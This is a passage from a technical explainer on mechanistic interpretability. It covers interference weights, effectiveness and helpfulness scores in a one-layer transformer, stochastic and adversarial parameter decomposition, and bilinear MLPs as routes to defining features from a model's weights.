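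Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that alignment researchers can ignore interference weights, or at least that these weights matter much less than real ones. They aren't fully convinced, and they say the claim needs serious scrutiny. They also suggest that analysing a whole model through its global connections may depend on whether the claim is true. Interference weights were the main reason their team turned to studying one prompt at a time.

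### Correcting virtual weights with co-activation

Ameisen and colleagues tried to reduce interference by taking into account how often features are active together. Their simpler correction, expected residual attribution (ERA), is the average contribution that feature i makes to feature j through the residual stream, counting only positions where j is active:

ERA_ij = E[z_i · 1(z_j > 0)] · V_ij

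Here E is an average over a corpus, and 1(z_j > 0) equals 1 when feature j is active and 0 otherwise. Since features often have mixed meanings when they are only weakly active, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) gives more weight to positions where j is strongly active:

TWERA_ij = (E[z_i · z_j] / E[z_j]) · V_ij

Suppose that we run a model on 1,000 tokens and that the target feature is active at strength 4 on 50 of them and at strength 0.4 on another 50. Three earlier features, each with strength 2 when active, have positive virtual weights to the target:

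| Earlier feature | Virtual weight | When it is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | The 50 tokens where the target is at 4 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.9 | The 50 tokens where the target is at 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| C | 1.5 | Only where the target is inactive | 0 | 0 |

C has the largest virtual weight, but both corrections remove it because it is never active at the same time as the target. ERA still ranks B above A. TWERA reverses them, since A is active when the target fires strongly. (The numbers are invented.)

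Both corrections require running the model and its transcoder on a corpus. ERA uses the average activation of each earlier feature at positions where the target feature is active. TWERA uses the target's average activation and the average product of the target's and earlier feature's activations. Neither requires storing the text, but a different corpus would give different scores.

When Ameisen and colleagues re-sorted the connections of the game-name feature by TWERA, many more of them made sense. The list still included a feature for ultimate frisbee and another that promotes game names, but many unrelated features no longer appeared. They also checked 1,000 features for co-activation across about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive virtual weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in that sample. They call this suggestive, since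 a larger sample might have included cases where those features were active together.

TWERA has two weaknesses. Many connections with extremely small virtual weights get high scores, so the co-activation statistics can matter more than the weights they are supposed to correct. Golimblevskaia and colleagues argue that this limits TWERA's reliability as a weight-based method. TWERA also handles inhibition poorly. If one feature always keeps another inactive, the two are never active together, so the connection scores zero despite being fully effective. If C in the table were replaced by a feature that did this with a weight of −1.5, the score would still be 0.

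Another option is to study only features active on a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features were interpretable without correction. For instance, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promotes features for sums ending in 5.

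Judging only by the text that activates it, the researchers had mistaken a feature of this kind for one that represents sums ending in 5. The two are easy to confuse because both fire just before a 5, but they have different places in the circuit. In this case, an account based on computation is more accurate than a label based on text. That account still depended on inputs, because the researchers used the sums to select the features and to plot exactly when each one fires.

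### Scoring the connections of a one-layer model

The toy models have known circuits but don't model language, and the 18-layer model is too large for anyone to test each connection. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) uses a model between the two, a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters trained on English text and code. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and four attention heads. The model has no normalisation, so every route through it is an exact product of matrices.

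They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on the MLP layer and computed every virtual weight among the tokens, positions, features and logits. Tokens and positions together make 5,120 possible inputs, which gives the following totals:

| Connections | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Inputs to logits, directly | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to features, directly | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 16.8 million |
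| Inputs to logits, through the four heads | 83.9 million |
| Inputs to features, through the four heads | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of inputs that determine attention, in the four heads | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, over 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. With a correction for the transcoder's error, the expanded version gives exactly the same outputs as the original. Whether the features are correct is also less of a worry with a single layer, because most of these connections start or end at the vocabulary, and many do both.

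Turner and colleagues give each connection two scores. Effectiveness measures how much a connection changes the model's output. If a is the list of changes that the connection makes to the logits, and p is the list of next-token probabilities, then

effectiveness = ½ · E[Var_p(a)]

Var_p(a) is the variance of the changes, with each token weighted by its probability. It is zero if all the logits change by the same amount, since the softmax ignores such a shift. The formula estimates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the connection. For a weight w that leads directly to the logit of token j, from a source with activation s, it becomes

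effectiveness = ½ · w² · E[s² · p_j · (1 − p_j)]

A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its token is never a likely continuation. With s = 1, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of about 0.0000045. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.1 has an effectiveness of 0.045, 10,000 times higher.

Effectiveness doesn't show whether the change improves the prediction. For this the researchers use helpfulness, the average increase in loss when they remove the connection, which is the ΔL of the toy models. For a weight that leads directly to a logit, it is

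helpfulness = E[log(1 − p_j · (1 − e^(−s·w))) + s·w · 1(j is the correct token)]

The logarithm is negative for a positive weight because promoting token j takes probability away from every other token. The second part is the benefit when j comes next. If s and w are 1 and p_j is always 0.1, the logarithm is about −0.065, so the weight helps only if token j comes next in more than 6.5% of cases.

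### Large weights that mislead

In one example from the study, the model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN", however, leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The second part of the helpfulness formula is therefore always zero for this weight, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because it is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The researchers believe they are the first to demonstrate an interference weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

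Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list and brings "T" and "E" to the top. The other high-ranking tokens are also plausible endings in capital letters.

Large weights can be helpful. For example, a feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the Chinese full stop and to fragments of Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. Sorting by effectiveness doesn't always remove misleading weights. For a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, this sorting lowers the rank of irrelevant Arabic-script tokens but leaves some harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones.

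One feature fires on newlines, most strongly in code that declares one item after another. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it depends on where a token is. The weight from the newline token is only weakly positive and far down the list. Other whitespace tokens have the strongest negative weights, even though the feature sometimes fires weakly on them.

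The position weights have little influence on when the feature fires, because positions also affect it through attention and the two effects nearly cancel. The remaining input is almost constant and reaches at most about 30% of what is required for the feature to fire. The main signal comes from attention to earlier tokens such as "public" and ");", which indicate that the text is code. Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this signal, but the other whitespace tokens have negative direct weights, so they need much more of it to activate the feature. In effect, attention detects the code, and the direct weights prevent the feature from firing on most tokens other than newlines.

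These inhibiting weights are among the feature's most effective and most helpful. TWERA would tend to miss them because it scores only connections between features that are active together. Effectiveness captures them because Turner and colleagues recompute whether the feature would fire without each weight, so the measure counts a weight's effect in keeping the feature off.

A definition based on connections can evidently explain what this feature does, but a list of its largest weights would have given the wrong explanation. The researchers needed the effectiveness scores, which they computed on about 537 million tokens. They also checked 271 passages to see how the position effects cancel.

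### How many connections matter

To see whether the same pattern holds across the whole model, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 connections and measured their helpfulness on a billion tokens. Connections with low effectiveness had almost no effect on the loss, those with moderate effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful, and those with the highest effectiveness were all helpful. In each group of connections, the most effective helpful one was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

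They then removed connections from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats (the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms). Removing 70% of the connections increased the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% increased it by about 0.07. Removing the smallest weights first worked far worse. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million connections, in a model that originally had 2.9 million parameters. Keeping only 1%, which is slightly more weights than the original had, seriously damaged performance.

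A better score might allow more pruning, so the researchers also estimated how many connections are helpful. In a random sample of 7,765, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness. This figure probably overstates how many matter, because the values cluster around zero and many connections could count as helpful with only a negligible effect. Still, the share remained in the tens of percent when the researchers counted only connections whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero.

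Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping the most helpful 2.43% of connections would preserve 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%. In the full model, 2.43% is about 8 million connections, nearly three times the original number of parameters. That increase might be worthwhile if all 8 million were easy to interpret. However, the estimate adds up the effects of removing connections one at a time. Nobody has built a model with only those 8 million connections, because finding them would require measuring the helpfulness of every connection.

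### The need for a better basis

Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading a model's global connections. They suspect that no other way of scoring individual weights would do much better, and that the main obstacle is the choice of units. The same model can have many connections or few, depending on which units we use to describe it.

For example, suppose that 1,000 tokens can end a word and another 1,000 can begin one. A rule that word-beginning tokens tend to follow word-ending tokens requires a million connections between individual tokens. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", the rule requires one connection between the units and 2,000 connections from the tokens to the units. The million connections could all be helpful, so no pruning method that keeps the helpful ones would produce the simpler description.

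The transcoder's features may also add unnecessary connections, because some of them still have several meanings, and the four attention heads probably do too. One alternative is to train a model with mostly zero weights from the start. Another is to look for parameter components, which are pieces of the weights. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that nobody has tested whether this separates intended connections from interference in a case where the interference is known.

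This is a problem for defining features by their connections, because we have to choose a set of features before we can compute the connections between them. Turner and colleagues suggest using their two scores to compare possible sets. They expect that with a better set, the vast majority of connections would be ineffective or harmful, leaving a small number of helpful ones to interpret.

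## Defining mechanisms in the parameters first and features second

If a model's connections only make sense in the right units, researchers could look for those units in the weights. They would first split the weights into mechanisms and then define features by what activates each mechanism. This reverses the usual order, in which researchers decompose activations into features and then study the connections.

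### Features of the activations and features of the model

The main argument for starting from the weights is that activations reflect the data as well as the model. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain the statistical structure of a layer's activations, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. The essay argues that decomposing each layer's activations in isolation is likely to produce features of the activations.

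Suppose a model computes a function of two numbers, x and y, without using any relationship between them, but every pair (x, y) in the data lies on a complicated curve. The activations then lie on a curve too, and an SAE would describe that curve in detail, although nothing in the model depends on it.

An SAE can also miss structure that the model uses. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features will learn one for each combination, because then only one feature has to be active at a time, whereas separate features for colour and shape would need two. Another model could have the same activations but later layers that read the combinations, so the activations alone can't determine which features a model uses.

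A third example involves by-products of computation. Suppose an MLP layer approximates x² with a weighted sum of ten ReLU neurons. The neurons' activations have ten dimensions, but the next matrix uses only one direction, the weighted sum itself. An SAE would probably find several directions, none of them the right one. With a single function, the right direction is easy to spot in the output weights. It is much harder to find if 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions at once, and the wrong directions could still have top-activating examples that look meaningful.

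In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one reader objected that researchers can already test whether a model uses a feature by removing it. The reply was that this test gives some evidence but doesn't distinguish the model's own feature from a nearby direction. Another reader saw little harm in an SAE that finds the right features but divides them up differently from the model. The reply was that one could defend individual neurons in the same way, because they also contain all the information. The reader answered that "red square" is much easier to understand than raw neuron activations, and that the effects of "red square" and "red circle" together give the effect of "red".

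The point about neurons seems right if the aim is to define a feature by its role in the computation. But the reader's answer is still persuasive for someone who only wants to know which concepts a model represents.

Transcoders use more information about the computation than SAEs do, but they don't remove the problem. If an MLP only rotates a two-dimensional space, a transcoder could still cut a curve in that space into many segments and map each one to its rotated version. It would then describe one simple operation as many separate features.

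### A feature as whatever activates a mechanism

Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, proposes that a feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. On this view mechanisms are the basic units, and features depend on them. A set of parameter components counts as the network's mechanisms if it meets three requirements:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
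- Minimality: as few components as possible are needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on any given input.
- Simplicity: each component involves as little computational machinery as possible.

For example, if one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing that component should make no difference on inputs that don't use the fact.

Defining mechanisms without mentioning features avoids the circularity in "Toy Models of Superposition", where deciding what counts as a feature required knowing what a larger network would treat as one. The definition of a feature still refers to inputs, but the weights determine which properties of the input qualify. For example, "verbs of return" is a feature only if some component responds to it.

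In a comment on the post, Adam Shai replaced "parameter" with "activation" in the key passage and argued that it worked just as well. He suggested that activation methods could also define features through mechanisms, by treating a mechanism as a circuit of decomposed activations. Sharkey replied that parameter decomposition keeps most of the earlier ideas but would probably reduce confusion about words such as "feature" and "circuit". This doesn't really answer the objection. The post itself contains a better answer, which is that parameter components have to add up to a fixed set of weights, whereas nothing limits the number or sparsity of the features in an activation dictionary.

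But infinitely many sets of components add up to the same weights. The definition therefore depends on how researchers measure minimality and simplicity.

### Rank-one subcomponents and random ablation

The earliest method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), gave each component a value for every weight in the network, so storing one component took as much memory as storing the whole network. For each input, APD used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered, then ran the network with only the k highest-scoring components. The results depended heavily on k, and researchers usually don't know the right value in advance.

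Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. A subcomponent reads one direction, v_c, and writes another, u_c, much like the encoder and decoder vectors of a dictionary feature. In the row notation used above, a matrix W becomes

x·W ≈ Σ_c (x·v_c) · u_c

A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations in superposition. Subcomponents that matter on the same inputs can later be grouped into a full component.

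The method gives each subcomponent a causal importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1, which depends on the input x. An importance of 0 means researchers can remove any amount of the subcomponent without changing the network's output, and 1 means they can't remove any of it without changing the output. Measuring this directly would take too many runs, so the method trains a small neural network for each subcomponent to predict that subcomponent's importance from x·v_c.

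During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask:

m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) · r_c

Here r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.25 therefore gets a mask between 0.25 and 1. If W′ stands for the masked weights and f for the network's output, the main losses are

L_faithfulness = average of (original weight − sum of the subcomponents' values for it)²

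L_reconstruction = average of D(f(x | W′), f(x | W))

L_minimality = Σ_c |g_c(x)|^p

D measures the difference between two outputs, for instance by KL divergence, and p is a positive number. The full loss is

L = L_faithfulness + β₁·L_reconstruction + β₂·L_layerwise + β₃·L_minimality

where L_layerwise is the reconstruction loss with only one layer masked at a time, which makes training less noisy. There is no term for simplicity, because each subcomponent already has rank one and lies in a single matrix.

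Random masking prevents subcomponents from being wrongly classified as unimportant. Suppose one subcomponent adds 2 to an output and another subtracts 2. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that always removed them together would misclassify both as unimportant. With random masks, one often stays on while the other is mostly off, which changes the output, so both count as important.

Random masks also prevent SPD from learning a lookup table. If SPD always removed unimportant components completely, it could learn a separate component for every training example that reproduces the right output only for that example. Such components would not explain how the network works. Under random masks, many of them would be partly on at once and make the output wrong.

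### Five mechanisms in two dimensions

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on the five-feature toy network, whose feature directions form a regular pentagon in two dimensions. These directions are the rows of the matrix W, which the network uses first to compress its input and then to rebuild it. Since W has rank 2, two subcomponents could sum to it, but most inputs would need both. With five subcomponents, one for each row, an input with a single active feature needs only one.

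We can then ablate the other four in any combination. When only feature 1 is active, they read nothing from the input. In the rebuilding step, the bias and the ReLU already set their outputs to zero, and shrinking their readings with a mask between 0 and 1 doesn't change that.

SPD had 20 subcomponents available and used five, which matched the rows of W almost exactly. Their average cosine similarity with the rows was 1.000, and their lengths were 99.3% of the correct lengths. The result held across random seeds, and SPD did equally well with 40 features in 10 dimensions. APD's components were about 10% too short.

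A mechanism can matter even when the feature we would name it after is absent. When features 1 and 3 are active together, interference makes the network output 0.31 for feature 2. Removing the second subcomponent would change that output to zero, so it is causally important on this input. By Sharkey's definition, taken literally, this mechanism's feature is "feature 2, or features 1 and 3 together". That accurately describes the network, but it isn't the feature the network was built to store.

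Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted a 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, between the two steps. SPD again found five subcomponents for W, plus two for the identity matrix. These two should both matter on almost every input, so they belong together as one rank-two mechanism. APD failed to find the correct mechanisms in this network.

Any rotation in two dimensions works the same way, and the identity is a rotation by zero degrees. A quarter turn sends (a, b) to (−b, a). One subcomponent can read (1, 0) and write (0, 1), while the other reads (0, 1) and writes (−1, 0). On the input (3, 2), the first contributes (0, 3) and the second (−2, 0), which add to (−2, 3). Other pairs of read directions would work equally well, so the individual subcomponents have no special meaning, but their sum is always the same rotation.

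Random masks penalise splitting the identity matrix into five subcomponents that each copy one direction of the pentagon. This split would lower SPD's minimality loss, because each input would need one subcomponent instead of two. But the five subcomponents add up to 2.5 times the identity, so to satisfy faithfulness the decomposition would need others that subtract 1.5 times the identity and supposedly never matter. If the masks left these on and switched off the four unused copies, the direction of feature 1 would come out multiplied by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 instead of unchanged.

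### From toy networks to a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, extended the approach to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embedding. The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps the random masks and adds masks chosen to make the error as large as possible. To find them, it starts from a set of masks and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that increases the error, without reducing any mask below its subcomponent's causal importance.

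VPD also adds a simplicity term, because a rank-one matrix can still perform two unrelated computations. If two subcomponents read v₁ and v₂ but write the same direction u, their sum reads v₁ + v₂ and writes u, so it also has rank one. The simplicity term penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs. The penalty rises slightly faster than the frequency, so one subcomponent that is important on 20% of tokens is penalised more than two that are important on 10% each. VPD also gives each weight matrix an extra component for whatever the subcomponents leave out, so that all the components sum exactly to the original matrix.

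The researchers decomposed the model's 24 weight matrices, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. Of the 38,912 available subcomponents, 9,972 were in use, and on average 205 of these (about 2%) were causally important at each position in the text.

The loss on new text was 2.72 with all subcomponents left on and only the extra components removed, compared with 2.71 for the original model. It rose to 2.84 with random masks, and to 2.99 when each mask was set to its subcomponent's causal importance. The original model had reached a loss of 2.99 after 9.4% of its training compute, so the subcomponents that count as important perform only as well as a much weaker model.

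The adversarial test went worse. The more steps Braun and colleagues used to search for harmful masks, the further the output moved from the original:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

At a divergence of 0.83, the masked model gives tokens about 44% of their original probability (as a geometric mean over the original model's predictions), and at 40 nothing is left of the original behaviour. The search can weaken subcomponents only to the extent that they count as unimportant, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal.

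For a given number of active units, VPD reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders trained in the standard way. Part of this advantage came from different training, because VPD optimises the model's final output and transcoders usually optimise each layer's output. When Braun and colleagues gave the methods matching objectives, VPD's overall lead disappeared, though its results depended less on being tested with the objective used in training. VPD's subcomponents were about as interpretable as the features of layer-by-layer transcoders, but only after the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could spot the odd example out.

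### Mechanisms found in the model

Some of the clearest examples are in the second attention layer. Two subcomponents, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Together they make the model attend to recent tokens in several heads at once. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to nearby positions, but removing the other query subcomponents didn't. This supports the suspicion that a role in attention need not belong to a single head.

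To find such pairs, the researchers calculated how strongly each query subcomponent interacts with each key subcomponent at every distance between tokens, including the rotary encoding that Liu and Deng's formula leaves out. The calculation uses the weights and, from data, only whether each subcomponent's activation is usually positive or negative when it matters.

Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains". Its activation is large on most of these verbs, but it is usually causally important only if a word like "it" or "there" came before, as in "there is a problem". The subcomponent can change the attention pattern only if there is a matching key, and two key subcomponents respond to words like "it" and "there". The match is fairly crude, because the verb can also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

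This example shows that Sharkey's definition is ambiguous. If a property "activates" a mechanism whenever the subcomponent reads something, the feature is a class of verbs. If the mechanism also has to matter to the output, the feature is closer to "one of these verbs after 'it' or 'there'". Requiring causal importance fits the idea of a computational feature better, but it makes the feature depend on other mechanisms in the model as well as the one that supposedly defines it.

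Braun and colleagues also traced whole predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. One path carries the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost", and another promotes pronouns in response to "lost". The researchers searched for a set of subcomponents that could still produce "her" under adversarial masks. They needed 150 subcomponents, and the masks still lowered the probability to 0.443. When they instead searched for the smallest set that could produce "her" with all other subcomponents switched off, they found six, which together raised the probability to 0.895.

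These six subcomponents are only part of the mechanism. They can produce the answer, but under adversarial masks its probability fell below 0.0005, because the set leaves out subcomponents that suppress competing predictions. If this is typical, many published circuits that researchers found by switching everything else off are probably too small.

Some subcomponents have no single clear role. One on the path from "princess" responds to female names and to text about women, but also in other contexts, perhaps scientific ones. The researchers had hoped splitting the weights would separate such functions.

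The researchers edited the model by taking a subcomponent that is important at the start of emoticons and replacing its write vector with a direction that promotes "o". They wanted the model to turn any emoticon into a surprised face, and this worked, with some side effects. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better, and the researchers admit that they picked a favourable case. Still, the edit confirms that the subcomponent affects what its description implies it should.

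### The part played by the training data

The subcomponents of a finished decomposition are vectors that don't change with the input. But researchers choose those vectors by minimising losses on training data, so a different dataset could yield different mechanisms from the same weights.

The first matrix of the five-feature network shows how. Let e₁ and e₂ be the input directions of features 1 and 2, and d₁ and d₂ the directions that the network writes for them. Normally there is one subcomponent from e₁ to d₁ and another from e₂ to d₂. Now suppose that in the training data these two features always appear together at equal strength. The same weights can also be split into

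- a subcomponent that reads (e₁ + e₂)/2 and writes d₁ + d₂, and
- a subcomponent that reads (e₁ − e₂)/2 and writes d₁ − d₂.

The second of these always reads zero on such data, so only one subcomponent is needed, whereas the normal split needs two. Minimality now favours a single mechanism for the pair, although the weights haven't changed. On an input with feature 1 alone, both subcomponents would become important.

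*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* objects that SAE features depend heavily on the SAE's training data. The same criticism applies to some extent to parameter decomposition. Braun and colleagues even suggest decomposing a model on a narrow set of texts to find only the subcomponents relevant to those texts.

Defenders can reply that the data have less influence on the result here than with an SAE. Because the components have to add up to the original weights, no mechanism can be missing. At worst, as Sharkey puts it, some components are not as minimal or simple as they could be. In the example, the weights for feature 1 alone are still there, divided between two subcomponents. This is an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that the weights are divided into the right components.

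### Shared neurons and non-linear effects

Weights add linearly, but a network's neurons are nonlinear. Suppose two subcomponents contribute a and b to a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1). If both contributions are 0.6, the neuron outputs 0.2, and removing either subcomponent reduces the output to zero, so both are causally important. Both would also be important if the neuron computed ReLU(a + b), but then each would have an effect by itself. The list of important subcomponents is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how they combine.

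Networks often share neurons between features. Bushnaq and colleagues studied a network that computes x + ReLU(x) for 100 separate inputs with only 50 neurons. SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per input, each spread over many neurons. These subcomponents separate the functions well when few inputs are active at once. But when two active inputs feed the same neuron, its output is generally not the sum of what each would produce alone.

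Braun and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their diagrams for "princess" use gradients to estimate how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on that prompt, but nobody could calculate the model's output from them. Gradients can also underestimate an effect, for instance when attention is already almost entirely on one token. A preliminary analysis suggested that subcomponents interact in simpler ways than they might have. The researchers suspect this is because it would be hard to ablate many subcomponents safely if many of them interacted, but they call the evidence far from definitive.

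The definition can currently identify which pieces of the weights a computation needs, but a full account of what a computational feature does would also have to describe the function that combines them.

### Few components as a fact or a choice

Parameter decomposition relies on the assumption that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any given input. Braun and colleagues assume this because otherwise the network would have no separable parts to find. Even if the assumption is correct, the minimality loss rewards using fewer subcomponents, so a finding that each position needs 205 of them could reflect the penalty as much as the model.

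In the toy network with 50 neurons, SPD's results depended heavily on the penalty coefficient β₃. When β₃ was too low, a single input made many subcomponents important. At a middle value, SPD treated the matrix leading out of the neurons as one mechanism of rank 50. When β₃ was too high, it split that matrix into roughly 100 pieces, about one per input. APD had also found 100 pieces, which its developers thought was correct at the time. Bushnaq and colleagues think this was a mistake caused by a bad choice of k, but they say they were originally unsure what the true mechanisms in this matrix were, so the network couldn't independently test which decomposition was right.

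They reply that bad settings can be detected, because when β₃ was too high, the importances fell well below 1 and the reconstruction losses rose. If training had no noise and unused mechanisms had exactly no effect, even a tiny β₃ should be enough to make the correct decomposition the best one. SPD was also much less sensitive to β₃ than APD was to k, though its results on networks with several layers still varied with the random seed.

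Braun and colleagues ran VPD with half, twice and four times the original number of subcomponents. About the same number ended up in use each time, with similar reconstruction, whereas transcoders used more features when they had larger dictionaries. This is the best evidence that the number in use reflects the language model, and it suggests that VPD does not split mechanisms just because more subcomponents are available. However, the number in use still depends on the penalty.

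In a real network, most subcomponents probably have at least a small effect on the output, so someone has to decide which effects are small enough to ignore. Braun and colleagues suggest replacing the nearly yes-or-no importances with a sliding scale, which would give descriptions ranging from short and rough to long and accurate. They also say that nobody has a principled general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

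Researchers also have to decide how much robustness to adversarial masks to require. If they require too little, explanations of single inputs won't combine into an explanation of the whole model. If they require complete robustness, they may reject a good decomposition, because an adversary can add up the random interference from many unused parts until the output changes. Braun and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer, but they suggest requiring enough robustness for the ablations that researchers realistically expect to perform on the inputs they care about.

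## Whether the input distribution can be left out

An invented neuron with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, shows why it is hard to define a feature without saying which inputs occur:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The neuron outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. What it contributes to a model depends on the input distribution:

- If all four combinations of inputs occur, it computes AND.
- If x₂ is always 1, it cancels the −1 and the neuron copies x₁.
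- If x₁ and x₂ are never 1 at the same time, the output is always 0 and the neuron does nothing.

On one reading, this is the same feature in all three cases. The neuron computes the same function in each, anyone can work out that function from the weights, and the description would still be correct if a new kind of input appeared. On another reading, these are three different features, because a computational feature is defined partly by what it changes. Removing the neuron would lose an AND in the first case and a copy of x₁ in the second, and would make no difference in the third.

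Two neurons can also have the same role but different functions. If x₂ is always 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁) has the same role as the original. Their outputs differ only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, which never happens, so the training loss is the same for both.

Even calling the function "AND" assumes that x₁ and x₂ are always 0 or 1. If x₁ could be 3, the formula would give an output of 2 when x₂ is 0, and "AND" would no longer describe what the neuron does.

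### Bilinear MLPs

In an ordinary MLP, the nonlinear function makes it hard to work out from the weights how inputs combine. Many current language models use a gated MLP, where each hidden unit multiplies two readings of the input after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied a version that leaves out the nonlinear function. Hidden unit a has two read directions, w_a and v_a, and its activation is

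g_a = (x·w_a)(x·v_a)

Suppose we want to know what makes the layer write in a particular output direction, such as the one for the digit 5 in an image classifier. If c_a is the amount that unit a adds to this direction for each unit of activation, the total is

output = Σ_a c_a · (x·w_a)(x·v_a) = x·Q·xᵀ

Q = ½ Σ_a c_a · (w_aᵀ·v_a + v_aᵀ·w_a)

The matrix Q contains a weight for every pair of inputs. Averaging the two orders makes Q symmetric without changing the output, because x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same number. A symmetric matrix has eigenvectors r_i that are at right angles to each other, with real eigenvalues λ_i. If each eigenvector has length 1, then

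output = Σ_i λ_i · (x·r_i)²

Each eigenvector is a candidate feature. It adds one term to the output, and the only part of the input that affects this term is the component along that eigenvector. The eigenvalue determines whether the term is positive or negative.

For example, a unit that computes x₁·x₂ is a bilinear version of AND. Its matrix has ½ in the two off-diagonal positions and zeros on the diagonal. The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, which gives

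x₁·x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If both inputs are 1, the output is 1 − 0 = 1. If only one of them is 1, the two terms cancel. This is exact for every input, but it doesn't determine the unit's role, because the eigenvectors would be the same if x₂ were always 1 and the unit only copied x₁.

Pearce and colleagues trained bilinear classifiers on small images of handwritten digits and clothing. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, and the next two detect the bottom segment. The top eigenvectors of separately trained models had cosine similarities of 0.8–0.9, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%.

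In another test, a bilinear model had to answer "True" if an image resembled a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. Other researchers had worked out this rule from a different network, but they needed the dataset and a hint. The bilinear model had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector computed the similarity to the picture. This is strong evidence that weights alone can reveal what a small network does.

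But ignoring the small eigenvalues assumes something about the inputs. A term with an eigenvalue of 1 and a reading of 0.5 contributes 0.25, while a term with an eigenvalue of 0.1 and a reading of 3 contributes 0.9. The accuracy test shows only that such cases rarely matter for images of digits.

The choice of output directions to analyse is less obvious in a language model. Pearce and colleagues used SAE features, so their analysis started from a dictionary that depends on text. In a six-layer model trained on simple stories, they examined a feature that promotes positive words such as "good". It activates when a negation such as "not" occurs together with features that promote negative words. Its matrix resembles the one for x₁·x₂, with one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their terms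 cancel. When a negation is also present, the positive term dominates.

They admit that they picked this example. But across three language models with up to 16 layers, two eigenvectors were enough to predict most SAE features' activations with a correlation above 0.75. They measured the correlation on text where the feature was active, so this test of a weight-based description also relied on inputs.

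The method also scales poorly with depth. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the same idea, reports that the number of first-layer eigenvectors grows exponentially with the number of layers, so a four-layer model with 256 dimensions would have about 4.3 billion. It also reports that existing language models can be fine-tuned to become bilinear. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear models had only a slightly higher loss than standard ones for the same amount of data. However, *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) notes that bilinear models sometimes perform worse, and proposes a different activation function to close the gap.

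### Comparing whole models without data

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to entire transformers by also replacing the softmax in attention with products. It defines a score, computed from the weights alone, for how similar two such models are.

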